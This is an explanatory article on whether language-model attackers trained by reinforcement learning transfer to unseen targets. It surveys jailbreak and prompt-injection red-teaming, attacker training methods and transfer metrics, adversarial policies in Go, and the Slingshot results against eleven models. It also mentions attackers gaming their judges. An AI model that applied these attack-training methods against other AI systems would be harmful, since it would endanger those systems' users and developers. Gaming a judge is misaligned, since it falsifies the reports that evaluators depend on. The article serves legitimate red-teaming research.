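# Do attackers trained by reinforcement learning work on AI models they were not trained against?

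## How attackers are trained by reinforcement and what transfer means

Red teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking a system under controlled conditions to find weaknesses before anyone hostile does. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, red-team their models before release and now use other language models for part of the work. They train these models by reinforcement learning, which means training by trial and reward. One model, the attacker, writes many thousands of attacks on another, the target, and receives a reward whenever an attack works. Most attackers train against one target or a handful, but developers need to test many models and keep releasing new versions. Transfer means that an attacker still works on models it was not trained against.

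The testing covers two main kinds of attack. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a tester might ask a school chatbot trained not to write pupils' essays for a scene from a play in which a teacher reads a sample essay aloud. The jailbreak works if the scene contains the whole essay. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that an AI agent reads, meant to divert it from the user's task. A tester might hide an instruction in a soup recipe to end every summary with the word "pineapple", then ask the agent to summarise the recipe and check the last word. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, compares this to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone enters database commands into a web form. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a real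 case in which an OpenAI attacker got the AI agent running an office vending machine to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

*Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that human red teaming works well but is slow and expensive. Fixed collections of attacks are cheaper, but a model trained on a limited set soon resists the patterns in it and remains vulnerable to others. An automated attacker can keep producing new attacks. On scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection contest, the OpenAI attacker had a higher success rate than the human red teamers, though Wallace and colleagues add that people may still think of entire classes of attack it would miss.

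*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) began this line of work by having one language model write questions for a chatbot while a classifier flagged offensive replies. Before reinforcement learning, 3.7% of the questions drew an offensive reply. Afterwards more than 40% did, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". This repetition is an early case of mode collapse, in which an attacker settles on a single narrow style. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) used exploration methods from reinforcement learning to make the attacks more varied. Mode collapse matters for transfer because an attacker with only one kind of attack will work on a new model only if that model has the same weakness.

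### One training step

The trainer gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the essay out of the school chatbot. The attacker writes several attempts, say eight, and each goes to the target. A judge (another model or a simple program) uses the target's answer to score whether the attempt reached the goal. This score is the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the attacker's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes, so that text like the high-reward attempts becomes more likely and text like the rest less likely. The target's weights don't change. The process then repeats with the next goal.

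Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, ran this loop at NVIDIA with a small open model, Qwen3-8B, as the attacker. The attacker received a reward of −0.2 for an output that contained no readable attack, 0 for a readable attack that failed, and 1 for a success. On the kinds of goals used in training, the success rate rose from about 34% for the untrained model to 85% for the best trained one. When the target is an agent with tools, success can be checked mechanically. Nellessen and Kachman (2026), in *David vs. Goliath*, based their main reward on whether the target had carried out the forbidden action in a simulated bank, office or travel service.

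As a formula, training seeks the attacker weights φ that maximise

J(φ) = E[ r(g, M(p)) ]

where g is a goal from the training list, p is an attack that the attacker writes for it, M(p) is the target's answer, r is the reward, and E stands for the average over goals, attacks and answers. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, use essentially this objective for prompt injection, with the user's task and the document that hides the attack as further inputs. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, J is simply the probability that a fresh attack works.

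The reward formula includes only one fixed model, M, so it does not measure transfer. An attack that exploits a quirk of M gets the same reward as one that exploits a weakness common to all models. Training reinforces whichever the attacker happens to find first.

Several recent attackers are trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training models on mathematics problems. An older method, PPO, needs a second model, often about as large as the first, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO instead uses the average reward across a group of attempts, an idea the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as comparing several answers to one question. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation (a measure of spread). If two of eight attempts succeed,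 the average is 0.25, each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If only one succeeds, it scores about +2.6, so a rare success changes the weights more than a common one. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that step, so a well-defended target is hard to train against.

Standard GRPO also limits how much a single update can change the attacker and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. Some red-teaming studies drop or replace the penalty.

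### Preference optimisation and bandits

Not every study of transfer uses reinforcement learning in this strict sense. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) optimises the same kind of objective, the average harm in the target's answers, but does so with direct preference optimisation (DPO). The attacker writes a batch of attacks, a judge scores the target's answers, and high-scoring attacks are paired with low-scoring ones. Training then raises the probability of the better attack in each pair relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the attacker. Strict reinforcement learning, such as GRPO, repeatedly samples new attacks from the current attacker, and each one requires a query to the target, whereas DPO can train on the same stored pairs several times. But the improved attacker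 then writes a new batch and the cycle repeats, which makes the two methods more similar in practice than their names suggest.

A bandit method, which learns which options work best while trying them, can leave the attacker unchanged. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) kept its attacker fixed and trained a small network, with 2,201 weights in its smallest form, to choose the attacker's instructions. On each trial, the network picked one of 500 random combinations of a harmful request and known jailbreak tactics, the attacker wrote an attack from it, and the result was used to update the network. The paper calls this reinforcement learning, which is broadly correct, but the system learns only a preference among instructions, so only that preference can transfer.

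For *Red-Bandit*, Ziakas, Loo and colleagues (2025) trained ten attackers with a variant of GRPO, one for each style of attack, and used a bandit algorithm to choose among the styles when testing a target. During training, a safety classifier computed the reward from the attack alone. No target model was involved, so the attackers had not been trained against any of the models they were later tested on.

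### What "transfer" can mean

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls an attack direct if its makers built it on the system they test it on, and a transfer attack if they built it on a different system. Researchers use "transfer" for at least three different experiments, which can give different results.

The simplest test of transfer is replay, which means sending attacks written for one model to another model unchanged. Wallace and colleagues did this with attacks saved from their attacker's training run. Replay tests only those texts, so if they fail, the attacker that produced them might still be able to write others that work.

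In policy transfer, the trained attacker itself writes new attacks for the new target ("policy" is the reinforcement learning term for a learned way of acting). If the attacker gets no trial runs against the target and can't read its replies, it can't tell which model it faces, so it writes what it would have written for its source model, the one it trained against. This differs from replay mostly in how the attacks are selected. Testers tend to store attacks that have already succeeded somewhere, whereas new attacks haven't been filtered this way and can be written for goals that nobody has tried before.

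In policy transfer with queries, the attacker can try something on the new target, read the reply and adjust. The OpenAI attacker has a tool for running trial attacks on its target, the attacker of Nellessen and Kachman reads the target's replies as the conversation goes on, and the bandit of Ziakas and colleagues shifts towards the styles that are working. These adjustments need not change the attacker's weights, so the transfer can still be called "zero-shot", which means only that no further training took place. Success may mean that the training target and the new target share a weakness. It may equally mean that the attacker has become good at searching for whatever weakness is there, which is arguably more useful to a red teamer.

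Limbach and colleagues distinguish transfer across models from transfer across scenarios, such as harmful requests absent from training. When a study changes both the model and the requests, it is hard to tell which change caused a drop in attack success.

### Measures of success

The basic measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks or test cases in which the target does what the attacker wanted. The rate depends on how success is judged. Some studies count any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, while others use a language model to judge the answers. Both methods misclassify some answers.

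The attack success rate (ASR) depends even more on the number of attempts. ASR@k is the share of test cases in which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a 10% chance per attempt becomes 65% over ten attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison that scored one method on a single response per request and the other on the best of 392. Over 392 independent attempts, a 1% chance per attempt becomes 98%.

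The choice of k can reverse a ranking. Against OpenAI's GPT-4o, Ziakas and colleagues report an ASR@1 of 29.8% for one version of their method and 48.2% for Atoxia, an earlier method that reuses prompts optimised on a source model. At ten attempts, their method reaches 93.3% and Atoxia 82.4%. The bandit uses its first attempts to learn what works, and with a single attempt it can't apply what it learns.

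An untrained model can already write attacks that work, so a raw ASR on an unseen target is not enough to show transfer. Transfer gain corrects for this by subtracting the untrained attacker's ASR on that target from the trained attacker's. Retention divides the transferred attacker's ASR by the ASR of an attacker trained on the target. In a hypothetical case where an untrained attacker succeeds 30% of the time, a transferred one 40% and one trained on the target 80%, the transfer gain is 10 percentage points and the retention is 50%.

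The transferred attacker's 40% success rate is half the 80% rate of the attacker trained on the target, but an untrained attacker already succeeds 30% of the time. Training on the target adds 50 points, and only a fifth of that gain carries over. Both measures also depend on the number of attempts. If each attacker gets ten independent attempts per case, the success rates become roughly 97% for the untrained attacker, 99% for the transferred one and 100% for the one trained on the target. The transferred attacker's gain over the untrained one then shrinks to about two points, while its retention (its success rate divided by that of the attacker trained on the target) rises to 99%, even though the attackers haven't changed.

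Retention can also exceed 100%. Zymet and colleagues report 119% for a bandit trained on Mistral-7B and moved to Llama-3-70B, where it reached 18.4%, compared with 15.5% for a bandit trained on Llama-3-70B. The comparison probably favors the transferred bandit, which was already trained, because the 15.5% is an average over the other bandit's whole training run, including its weak early attempts.

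### What hangs on the answer

Transfer would save computing, because a developer could train one attacker and use it on every new release instead of training a new one each time. Zymet and colleagues put a training run at 70 to 120 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour), and Nellessen and Kachman needed 156. Those amounts are small for most laboratories. But the OpenAI attacker took roughly as much computing as the reinforcement-learning stage of a production GPT-5 model, and no developer will want to repeat that for every minor update.

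Transfer also determines how far a low ASR can be trusted. An attacker may fail on a new model because the model is robust or because the attacker is poorly suited to it, and the ASR alone can't distinguish the two. On their hardest held-out tasks, Nellessen and Kachman measured a success rate of 1.7% before training the attacker and 67.0% afterwards, against the same target. A tester who saw only the first figure would have called that target safe. Yin and colleagues point to prompt injection defences with reported attack success rates near zero that later failed, some of them completely, against attackers adapted to them.

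The last concern is misuse. Anyone can download an open model (one whose weights are public), train it as an attacker, and have it practise on other open models without any company seeing. A provider may notice thousands of failed attacks on its service, but it has much less to notice if the attacker practised elsewhere and needs only a few tries. Padmakumar and colleagues started from a model that had been through safety training, and it still became an effective attacker. Nellessen and Kachman trained an ordinary open model without any human examples of successful attacks, and it then succeeded 56.0% of the time against Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was not used in its training.

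## What theory and game-playing agents lead us to expect

Reinforcement learning steers an attacker towards whatever works best on its source model, and the best attack on one model can be useless on another. Take an invented case with two targets and three types of attack, which succeed at these rates:

| Attack type | Target 1 | Target 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 90% | 0% | 45% |
| b | 60% | 50% | 55% |
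| c | 10% | 80% | 45% |

Training on target 1 yields an attacker that uses only a, which succeeds 90% of the time on target 1 and never on target 2. Target 2 is still vulnerable, because c succeeds on it 80% of the time. Training on both targets equally yields an attacker that uses b, which has the highest average success rate. It succeeds 60% of the time on target 1 and 50% on target 2, less than the best attack on each. An attacker that can first find out which target it faces will use a on target 1 and c on target 2, succeeding 90% and 80% of the time. The attacker in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) may be able to do this, because it sees the target's reply after every turn before writing its next message.

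An attacker rewarded only for success gains nothing by keeping b or c in reserve. If it uses the three types with probabilities x, y and z, its expected reward on target 1 is 0.9x + 0.6y + 0.1z, which is highest when x is 1. Each attempt that uses b instead of a earns 0.3 less on average. We should therefore expect some mode collapse from long training, unless the trainer adds a reward for variety.

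Varying the attack helps once the attacker has more than one attempt. Suppose it can't identify its target and has two independent attempts. Using b both times succeeds on 84% of cases for target 1 and 75% for target 2. Using a and then c does better on both, with 91% and 80%. An attacker that could identify its target could reach 99% and 96% in two attempts. Training that scores each attempt separately won't produce the pair of a and c, because each averages 45% across the two targets, while b averages 55%.

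### Overfitting to an opponent

In game theory, a best response is the strategy that scores highest against a fixed opponent. Training an attacker against a frozen target is a search for a best response. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) formalise this by treating the fixed opponent's behaviour as part of the environment, which turns the two-player game into a one-player problem. A new opponent is then a new environment, so an attacker that succeeds against the original opponent is not guaranteed to succeed against the new one.

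Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much this matters. At DeepMind they trained pairs of agents to play laser tag on a small grid, where each agent sees only part of the map and scores by hitting the other with a beam. They repeated the training several times, changing nothing but the random seed, and then paired player 1 from one run with player 2 from another. Their measure, joint policy correlation, compares the two kinds of pairing:

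R₋ = (D̄ − Ō) / D̄

On the easiest map, pairs of agents that trained together scored 30.44 on average, and pairs that had not trained together scored 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. On the hardest map, the loss was 71.7%. The agents in each comparison had trained on the same game and map with the same method, and differed only by chance. The loss was 0.3% in another game about gathering apples and 2.2% in one about reaching a destination, presumably because those games need little coordination.

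The same calculation gives a loss of 94% in the three-attack example, where attackers average 85% on their own source models and 5% when swapped (0% for a on target 2, 10% for c on target 1). The analogy is limited because Lanctot and colleagues added both players' points together. Their figures therefore measure how well two agents play together, whereas an attacker succeeds when the target fails.

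The paper's remedy was to train each agent against a mixture of opponents. On the hardest map, this raised the score of agents that had not trained together from 5.71 to 15.90, but lowered the score of training partners from 20.15 to 18.72. On the middle map both scores rose, so agents can become more general without doing worse with their training partners.

Several papers describe language-model red teaming as a game. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) considers a Nash equilibrium, where neither attacker nor defender can gain by changing strategy alone. At that point the defender must answer every prompt safely, since otherwise the attacker could gain by always sending a prompt that gets an unsafe answer. *MAGIC* (2026) reaches a similar result for a game in which the defender moves second and gives the best reply to each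 prompt. If developers trained a model to this point, all attackers would score zero against it and transfer would no longer matter. Deployed models are far from this equilibrium, so which attack is best still depends on the model.

### Five explanations for failed transfer

A trained attacker's failure on a new model has at least five possible explanations, and a tester would want to tell them apart because they require different remedies.

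The attacker may have undergone **mode collapse**, settling on attacks that exploit one quirk of its source model. Its attacks should then look alike, so extra attempts on the new target should add little. Training again with another random seed might produce an attacker that fails on different models. More varied attacks should transfer better, even if they do no better on the source model. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) links mode collapse to training against a fixed target, and *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes variety part of the attacker's goal.

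**Model-specific weaknesses.** Safety training may leave different gaps in different models. If so, even an attacker that uses many types of attack will struggle against a new model when none of them exploits that model's gaps, and an attacker trained against the new model should find other types. Transfer should also be better within a family of related models than between families. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026), which trains attackers for jailbreaks spread over several messages, warns of weaknesses specific to one target or family.

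There is evidence that attacks transfer better between models that are similar, and not only in their safety training. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found that jailbreaks transfer better when they are strong against the source model and when the source and target represent text in similar ways internally. They then trained a source model to imitate a target's answers to harmless prompts only, and attacks built on the source transferred better to that target. Those answers contain no refusals to copy, so similar safety training alone doesn't seem to explain the result.

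**A gap in robustness.** The new model may be harder to attack by any method. Suppose target 2 in the example fell to each attack a third as often as target 1, at 30%, 20% and about 3%. Attack a would still be the best choice, so an attacker trained on target 1 would have a retention of 100% but an ASR of only 30%. If robustness explains the low ASR, an attacker trained directly on the new model should do poorly too. Attackers should also transfer more easily from robust models to weak ones than the other way. *Not All Turns Matter* suggests that this asymmetry may also arise because attackers trained on weak models learn a narrower set of attacks.

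**Exploitation of the judge.** An attacker may learn to produce exchanges that the judge wrongly scores as successes. This inflates its attack success rate (ASR) on the source model, so some of the apparent drop on a new model comes from losing false successes. If this has happened, the source ASR should fall when people or a second judge rescore the same exchanges. Using the same judge for every model can hide the problem, because a trick that fools the judge may work whichever model is answering and so be counted as successful transfer.

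An attack may fail on a deployed model because of that model's setup, which includes a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) and often filters and tools. If so, the attack should also fail on the source model when the tester gives it the same setup, and should work again when the tester restores the old one. This is the easiest explanation to check because it needs no second model.

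More than one of these explanations can apply to the same failure. Experiments with game-playing agents can distinguish some of them, because researchers can retrain a game program, change its settings and count wins without relying on a fallible judge.

### Attackers in simulated robot games

Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated robots that had learned to play by competing with each other for at least 680 million time steps. In one game, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The researchers stopped training the runner and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million time steps, rewarding the blocker only for winning. Instead of learning to block, it fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner lost its footing when it saw this. The new blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker.

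Two checks show how specific the attack was. A blocker that did nothing and one that moved at random each won less than 1% of games, so an odd-looking opponent was not enough to beat the runner. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games against the trained attacker, although this change made it do worse against the normal blocker.

Retraining the runner against the attacker cut the attacker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. The researchers then trained a new attacker against the retrained runner. It won at least as often as the first had, by tripping the runner instead of confusing it. The new attacker also beat the original runner. Attacks therefore transferred well only from the retrained runner to the original, as we would expect from a robustness gap.

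*Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Pan and Cambria, 2022) tested a different sort of transfer, between Atari video games. A learned attacker chose when to disturb the image that a game-playing agent saw. Scores combining damage and stealth were 0.75 to 0.98 in the game where the attacker was trained and 0.04 to 0.64 in others. Because the game changed along with the agent, the drop is only weak evidence about how attackers perform against new targets within one task.

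### Attackers against Go programs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. They trained an attacker by playing it against a frozen copy of KataGo, using only the attacker's own moves as training data. When looking ahead, the attacker used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker began with random weights and would have lost almost every game at first, so the researchers started it against early, weaker versions of KataGo and moved it to stronger ones as it improved.

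The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, choosing moves from its network alone. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game with the attacker ahead under the scoring rules in use. Changes in setup defeated this attack. The researchers barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, without changing its network, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games. Letting the original program search just 8 positions per move cut the attacker's win rate to 15%.

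The researchers repeated the training against the patched program and got a different attacker. It lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture. This "cyclic" attacker loses to human amateurs, but it won 97% of games against the unpatched program when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to play well above the best human level, and 72% when KataGo searched 10 million.

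Its success depended heavily on the target. Tseng, McLean and colleagues later tried it on a program they had built with a transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). The table combines results from the two studies and shows in brackets how many positions the target examined per move.

| Program attacked | Original cyclic attacker | After further training of the attacker |
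|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 version | 97% (4,096) | not applicable |
| Leela Zero | 6.1% (up to 40,000) | not tested |
| ELF OpenGo | 3.5% (80,000) | not tested |
| Transformer program | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) |
| KataGo, May 2023 version | 0 of 50 games (32) | 47% (4,096) |

Even a few wins are notable, since top human players almost never beat these programs. But the 2.5% win rate understated the weakness. After further training, the attacker exploited it to win 78% of games, even though its opponent used far more search.

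Human play gives stronger evidence that the weakness is widespread. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the cyclic strategy from the attacker's game records and used it to beat both KataGo and Leela Zero. The expert also won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program on a public server. Other players have used the strategy against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The trained attacker was at a disadvantage against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo because it kept predicting KataGo's replies, while a human could watch the real opponent and adjust. So the programs shared a weakness, and the attacker transferred poorly in large part because its skill at exploiting that weakness was specific to KataGo.

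Some weaknesses did differ, even between versions of KataGo. Wang and colleagues trained one attacker on the latest version and another on a version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. Each attacker did better against the version it had trained on, although the later version was the stronger player. If the versions had differed only in overall robustness, both attackers would have done better against the same one. The attacker that relied on early passing also became more specialized over time. It started its training on the older version, but its win rate against that version fell from above 90% to about 22% as it trained on the latest one.

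### Retraining the Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from cyclic positions. By May 2023, the original attacker won only about 6% of games even when KataGo played without search, but training the attacker further brought its win rate back up to 47% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo with more of this defensive training. One new attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 positions per move. Another used an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones, and won 91% of games at 512 positions per move.

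The researchers also ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to train. Both usually beat opponents from earlier rounds. The attackers' training data no longer included games from those earlier rounds, so the researchers think the newer attack strategies transferred to the older defenders. This result fits a robustness gap better than the comparison of ordinary KataGo versions does. One likely reason is that all the defenders here descended from one program and differed mainly in their training against cyclic attacks.

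The final defender still lost 42% of games to the final attacker at 65,536 positions. A separately trained attacker, using less than 5% of the defender's computing, won 81% of games at 512 positions but only 4% at 4,096. Retraining had made attacks require more computing but had not removed the weakness.

Later defences look better against existing attacks. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined a transformer with a conventional Go network and cut an attack's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) reports that retraining in other two-player games makes targets much more resilient to attackers produced by different algorithms. Given the Go results, it seems premature to call either defence robust before someone has trained a strong new attacker against it.

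Outside Go, *When Actions Disappear* (2026) trained an adversary to remove legal moves from agents playing poker and other games, and this attack also transferred across agents. Broad transfer is perhaps less surprising here, because removing a player's options interferes with its play more directly than tricking it does.

### How far Go bears on language models

The low transfer rates in Go poorly predict transfer between language models. Zymet and colleagues, who use a bandit to choose instructions for a fixed attacker, report retention of 86% and 98% in two transfers between language models. The corresponding figure for the transformer Go program is about 3%. The original attacker won 2.5% of games and the further-trained attacker won 78%, even though the latter faced a program using much more search.

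Part of this difference comes from how often the attackers succeed before training. A Go attacker that loses to amateurs almost never beats a strong program without its special trick, so nearly all its success comes from training. An untrained language model succeeds more often, which raises retention whether or not any training carries over. A Go attack also takes many moves, each of which depends on the opponent's last reply, so wrongly predicting a reply can ruin the attack. A single-message jailbreak doesn't depend on a series of replies, though an attack carried out over a long conversation is closer to the Go case.

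Language models may also have more weaknesses in common than Go programs do. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work showing that different models tend to learn similar fragile features, patterns that help with ordinary inputs but that an attacker can manipulate. That could make transfer easier than in Go, but the Go programs also shared a serious weakness, and the attacker still won few games.

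Go is more informative about defence. Tseng and colleagues chose it because it should favour the defender: the programs are far stronger than people, each turn allows a limited set of moves, and playing well already means resisting an opponent. Language models face a much wider range of inputs and must stay helpful while resisting attack. If retrained Go programs remain vulnerable to new attackers, a language model that stops an old attacker may well be vulnerable to new ones too. A tester can find out whether it is only by training an attacker against it or letting an existing one adapt to it.

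## One trained attacker tried on many unseen models

The most common way to study transfer is to train one attacker against one source model and then run it on several others. Nellessen and Kachman report unusually full results of this kind. They tested both their trained attacker, Slingshot, and untrained versions of it on the same 11 unseen targets, so readers can calculate the transfer gain.

### Training Slingshot against a Qwen agent

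Slingshot is a trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. It was trained against a source model, the larger Qwen2.5-32B, which acts as an AI agent with access to a simulated company's files, messages and bank account. Slingshot has no tools and can only talk to the agent. It tries to get the agent to do something the agent would normally refuse, such as handing over someone's passport and ID numbers. Nellessen and Kachman call this a tag-along attack. Unlike a prompt injection, the attack comes openly from someone the agent is talking to.

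Besides the mechanical check for success, the training reward included a language model's score for how coherent each attempt was. This score did not affect which attacks counted as successes, but training without it lowered the final ASR on the source model from 67.0% to 58.5%. Half of the training attempts faced an agent with ordinary instructions, and half faced one instructed to be vigilant about security. The transfer tests all used the vigilance instructions.

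From a pool of 575 tasks, the researchers picked 41 on which the untrained attacker succeeded against the source model in 1 to 6 of 100 attempts. On these tasks, more than 80% of the failures were explicit refusals. This selection made the tasks hard for the source model, but another model may not refuse some of them, which affects how we should read the results. Each attacker then made 100 attempts at each task against each target, or 4,100 attempts per target.

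Training the attacker cut the source model's refusal rate from 66.8% to 10.0%. The attacker learned to send short commands in the style of a system's own instructions, rather than the elaborate persuasion the researchers had expected. Letting it send three messages instead of one raised its peak attack success rate during training only slightly, from 73.1% to 77.4%.

### Results on eleven unseen models

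The researchers prompted the untrained attacker in two ways. The plain prompt stated the goal and the rules of the conversation, and the attack prompt added advice on strategy and avoiding suspicion. The table gives the ASR for each prompt and the transfer gain over each, in percentage points.

| Target | Untrained, plain prompt | Untrained, attack prompt | Trained | Gain over plain prompt | Gain over attack prompt |
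|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (source) | 0.5% | 1.7% | 67.0% | +66.5 | +65.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 26.1% | 9.5% | 57.8% | +31.7 | +48.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.7% | 28.3% | 56.0% | +15.3 | +27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.2% | 26.8% | 45.4% | +18.2 | +18.6 |
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 20.0% | 8.0% | 39.2% | +19.2 | +31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.1% | 0.5% | 19.3% | +17.2 | +18.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.4% | 3.3% | 14.4% | +5.0 | +11.1 |
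| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 0.6% | 11.5% | +11.1 | +10.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.4% | 2.1% | 5.6% | +5.2 | +3.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | no figure | 3.3% | 1.0% | no figure | −2.3 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 2.6% | 0.3% | −2.1 | −2.3 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0 | −1.2 |

The 56.0% ASR against Gemini, a closed model from another company, overstates how well the training transferred, because the untrained model already succeeded 40.7% of the time with plain requests. Training added only about 15 points, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap (28.1% to 53.7% untrained, 44.1% to 67.2% trained). Both attackers faced the same 41 tasks, so a task-by-task comparison might show a clearer difference. DeepSeek V3.1 is a better example of transfer, because the ASR against it more than doubled and the intervals don't overlap.

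The gain depends on which untrained attacker's success rate we subtract. Nellessen and Kachman treat the attack prompt as the stronger baseline, which is correct for the source model. But the plain prompt did much better on DeepSeek, Gemini and Meta-SecAlign, perhaps because scheming made the requests look more suspicious. It is safer to subtract the better of the two rates, which gives an average gain of about 10 points across the 11 unseen targets, compared with 65 on the source model. The way tasks were selected exaggerates this contrast, because it guaranteed that the source model's starting rate would be close to zero.

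Against Llama 3.1 70B, the trained attacker does slightly better than the untrained one with one attempt per task, but not with ten. With ten attempts, the trained attacker succeeds on 13.4% of tasks and the untrained one on 14.4%.

The paper reports identical plain-prompt results for the two Llama 3.1 models on every measure, including the confidence intervals, which suggests a copying error. Also, according to the appendix, the 67.0% on the source model comes from an attacker trained on conversations, but according to the main text, the transfer results come from one trained on single messages. The source row and the other rows may therefore describe two training runs, although the two kinds of training performed similarly on the source model.

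### When training makes the attacker worse

On Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5 Nano and Claude Haiku 3, the trained attacker did worse than the untrained attacker given the attack prompt, so the transfer gain was negative. The drop can only be a few percentage points because the untrained attacker rarely succeeded either, but it is large relative to that attacker's success rate. On GPT-5 Nano, the untrained attacker succeeded in roughly 107 of its 4,100 attempts and the trained one in about 12, and the confidence intervals for the two rates don't overlap. The evidence for Haiku is weaker. The untrained attacker's confidence interval there runs from 0% to 3.0%, so its successes probably came from a handful of tasks.

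The refusal rates suggest how training made the attacker less effective against GPT-5 Nano and Haiku. GPT-5 Nano refused 61.6% of attempts by the untrained attacker using the attack prompt, and 99.0% of the trained attacker's attempts. For Haiku, the rates were 69.9% and 99.5%. Both models also refused the trained attacker more often than they refused plain requests. Training had concentrated the attacker on one style that the source model complied with, and these two models apparently detect that style as an attack. The untrained attacker's attempts varied more, and some got through.

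On Llama 4 Maverick, refusals rose from 19.2% to 30.1%, but about 69% of the trained attacker's attempts failed without any refusal. In those cases, the agent may have misunderstood the request, asked a question or got a detail wrong. The researchers chose tasks so that failures on the source model would mostly be refusals, but this does not hold for other targets. A low ASR on Maverick is therefore weak evidence that its safety training works.

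A tester who ran only the trained attacker on GPT-5 Nano would miss most of the successes that the untrained attacker found. Running both and reporting the better result takes little extra work.

### Does shared safety training explain the pattern?

Nellessen and Kachman argue that models share weaknesses because they share safety training methods and data. They write that robustness depends on a model's "safety genealogy", not its architecture. Their evidence is that the attack works on models as different as Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini but fails on others.

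The other Qwen models are the best available test of this claim, since Alibaba presumably gave the whole Qwen2.5 family similar safety training. If shared safety training drove transfer, these models should be among the most vulnerable. But attacks succeeded 19.3% of the time against the 14B version and 14.4% against the 72B version, far less often than against DeepSeek and Gemini. Greater size can't fully explain these low rates, because the 14B model is smaller than the source model. As the researchers say, the results count against architecture as the explanation for transfer. But they count just as much against shared safety training, because the Qwen models share both an architecture and a developer with the source.

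One defence of the claim is that the 14B model's low ASR is only partly due to safety, since it refused just 29.7% of attempts and about half failed in some other way. That defence doesn't work for the 72B model, which refused 66.2%. Alibaba may also have trained the sizes differently. The paper has no independent information about any company's safety data, and it infers the link between Qwen and DeepSeek from the same transfer that the link is meant to explain.

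Much of the ranking reflects how readily each model carries out these particular tasks when simply asked. Across the ten unseen targets with both figures, the correlation between the plain-prompt ASR and the trained attacker's ASR is 0.94. (With the attack prompt, across all 11, it is about 0.77.) The four models that most often complied with a plain request are also the four on which the trained attacker did best.

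Angell and colleagues offer another possible explanation, which is similarity in how models represent text. They checked how often two models placed the same prompts close together, using 10,000 harmless prompts. Among 380 ordered pairs of open models, no highly similar pair showed weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. They measured transfer by how well an attack's strength on one model predicts whether it will succeed on the other, so a pair can score well even if few attacks succeed against one of the models. The Qwen results could therefore fit their account if the tasks that Slingshot achieves most reliably on the 32B model are also the ones it achieves on the 14B and 72B models, which task-by-task results would show. However, Angell and colleagues used a fixed set of jailbreaks, so their finding may not hold for trained attackers.

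### A defence that seemed to backfire

Meta-SecAlign-8B is a version of Llama 3.1 8B with extra training against prompt injection. Slingshot succeeded against it 39.2% of the time, compared with 11.5% against the original Llama. Nellessen and Kachman conclude that training a model hard against one kind of attack may weaken its general safety.

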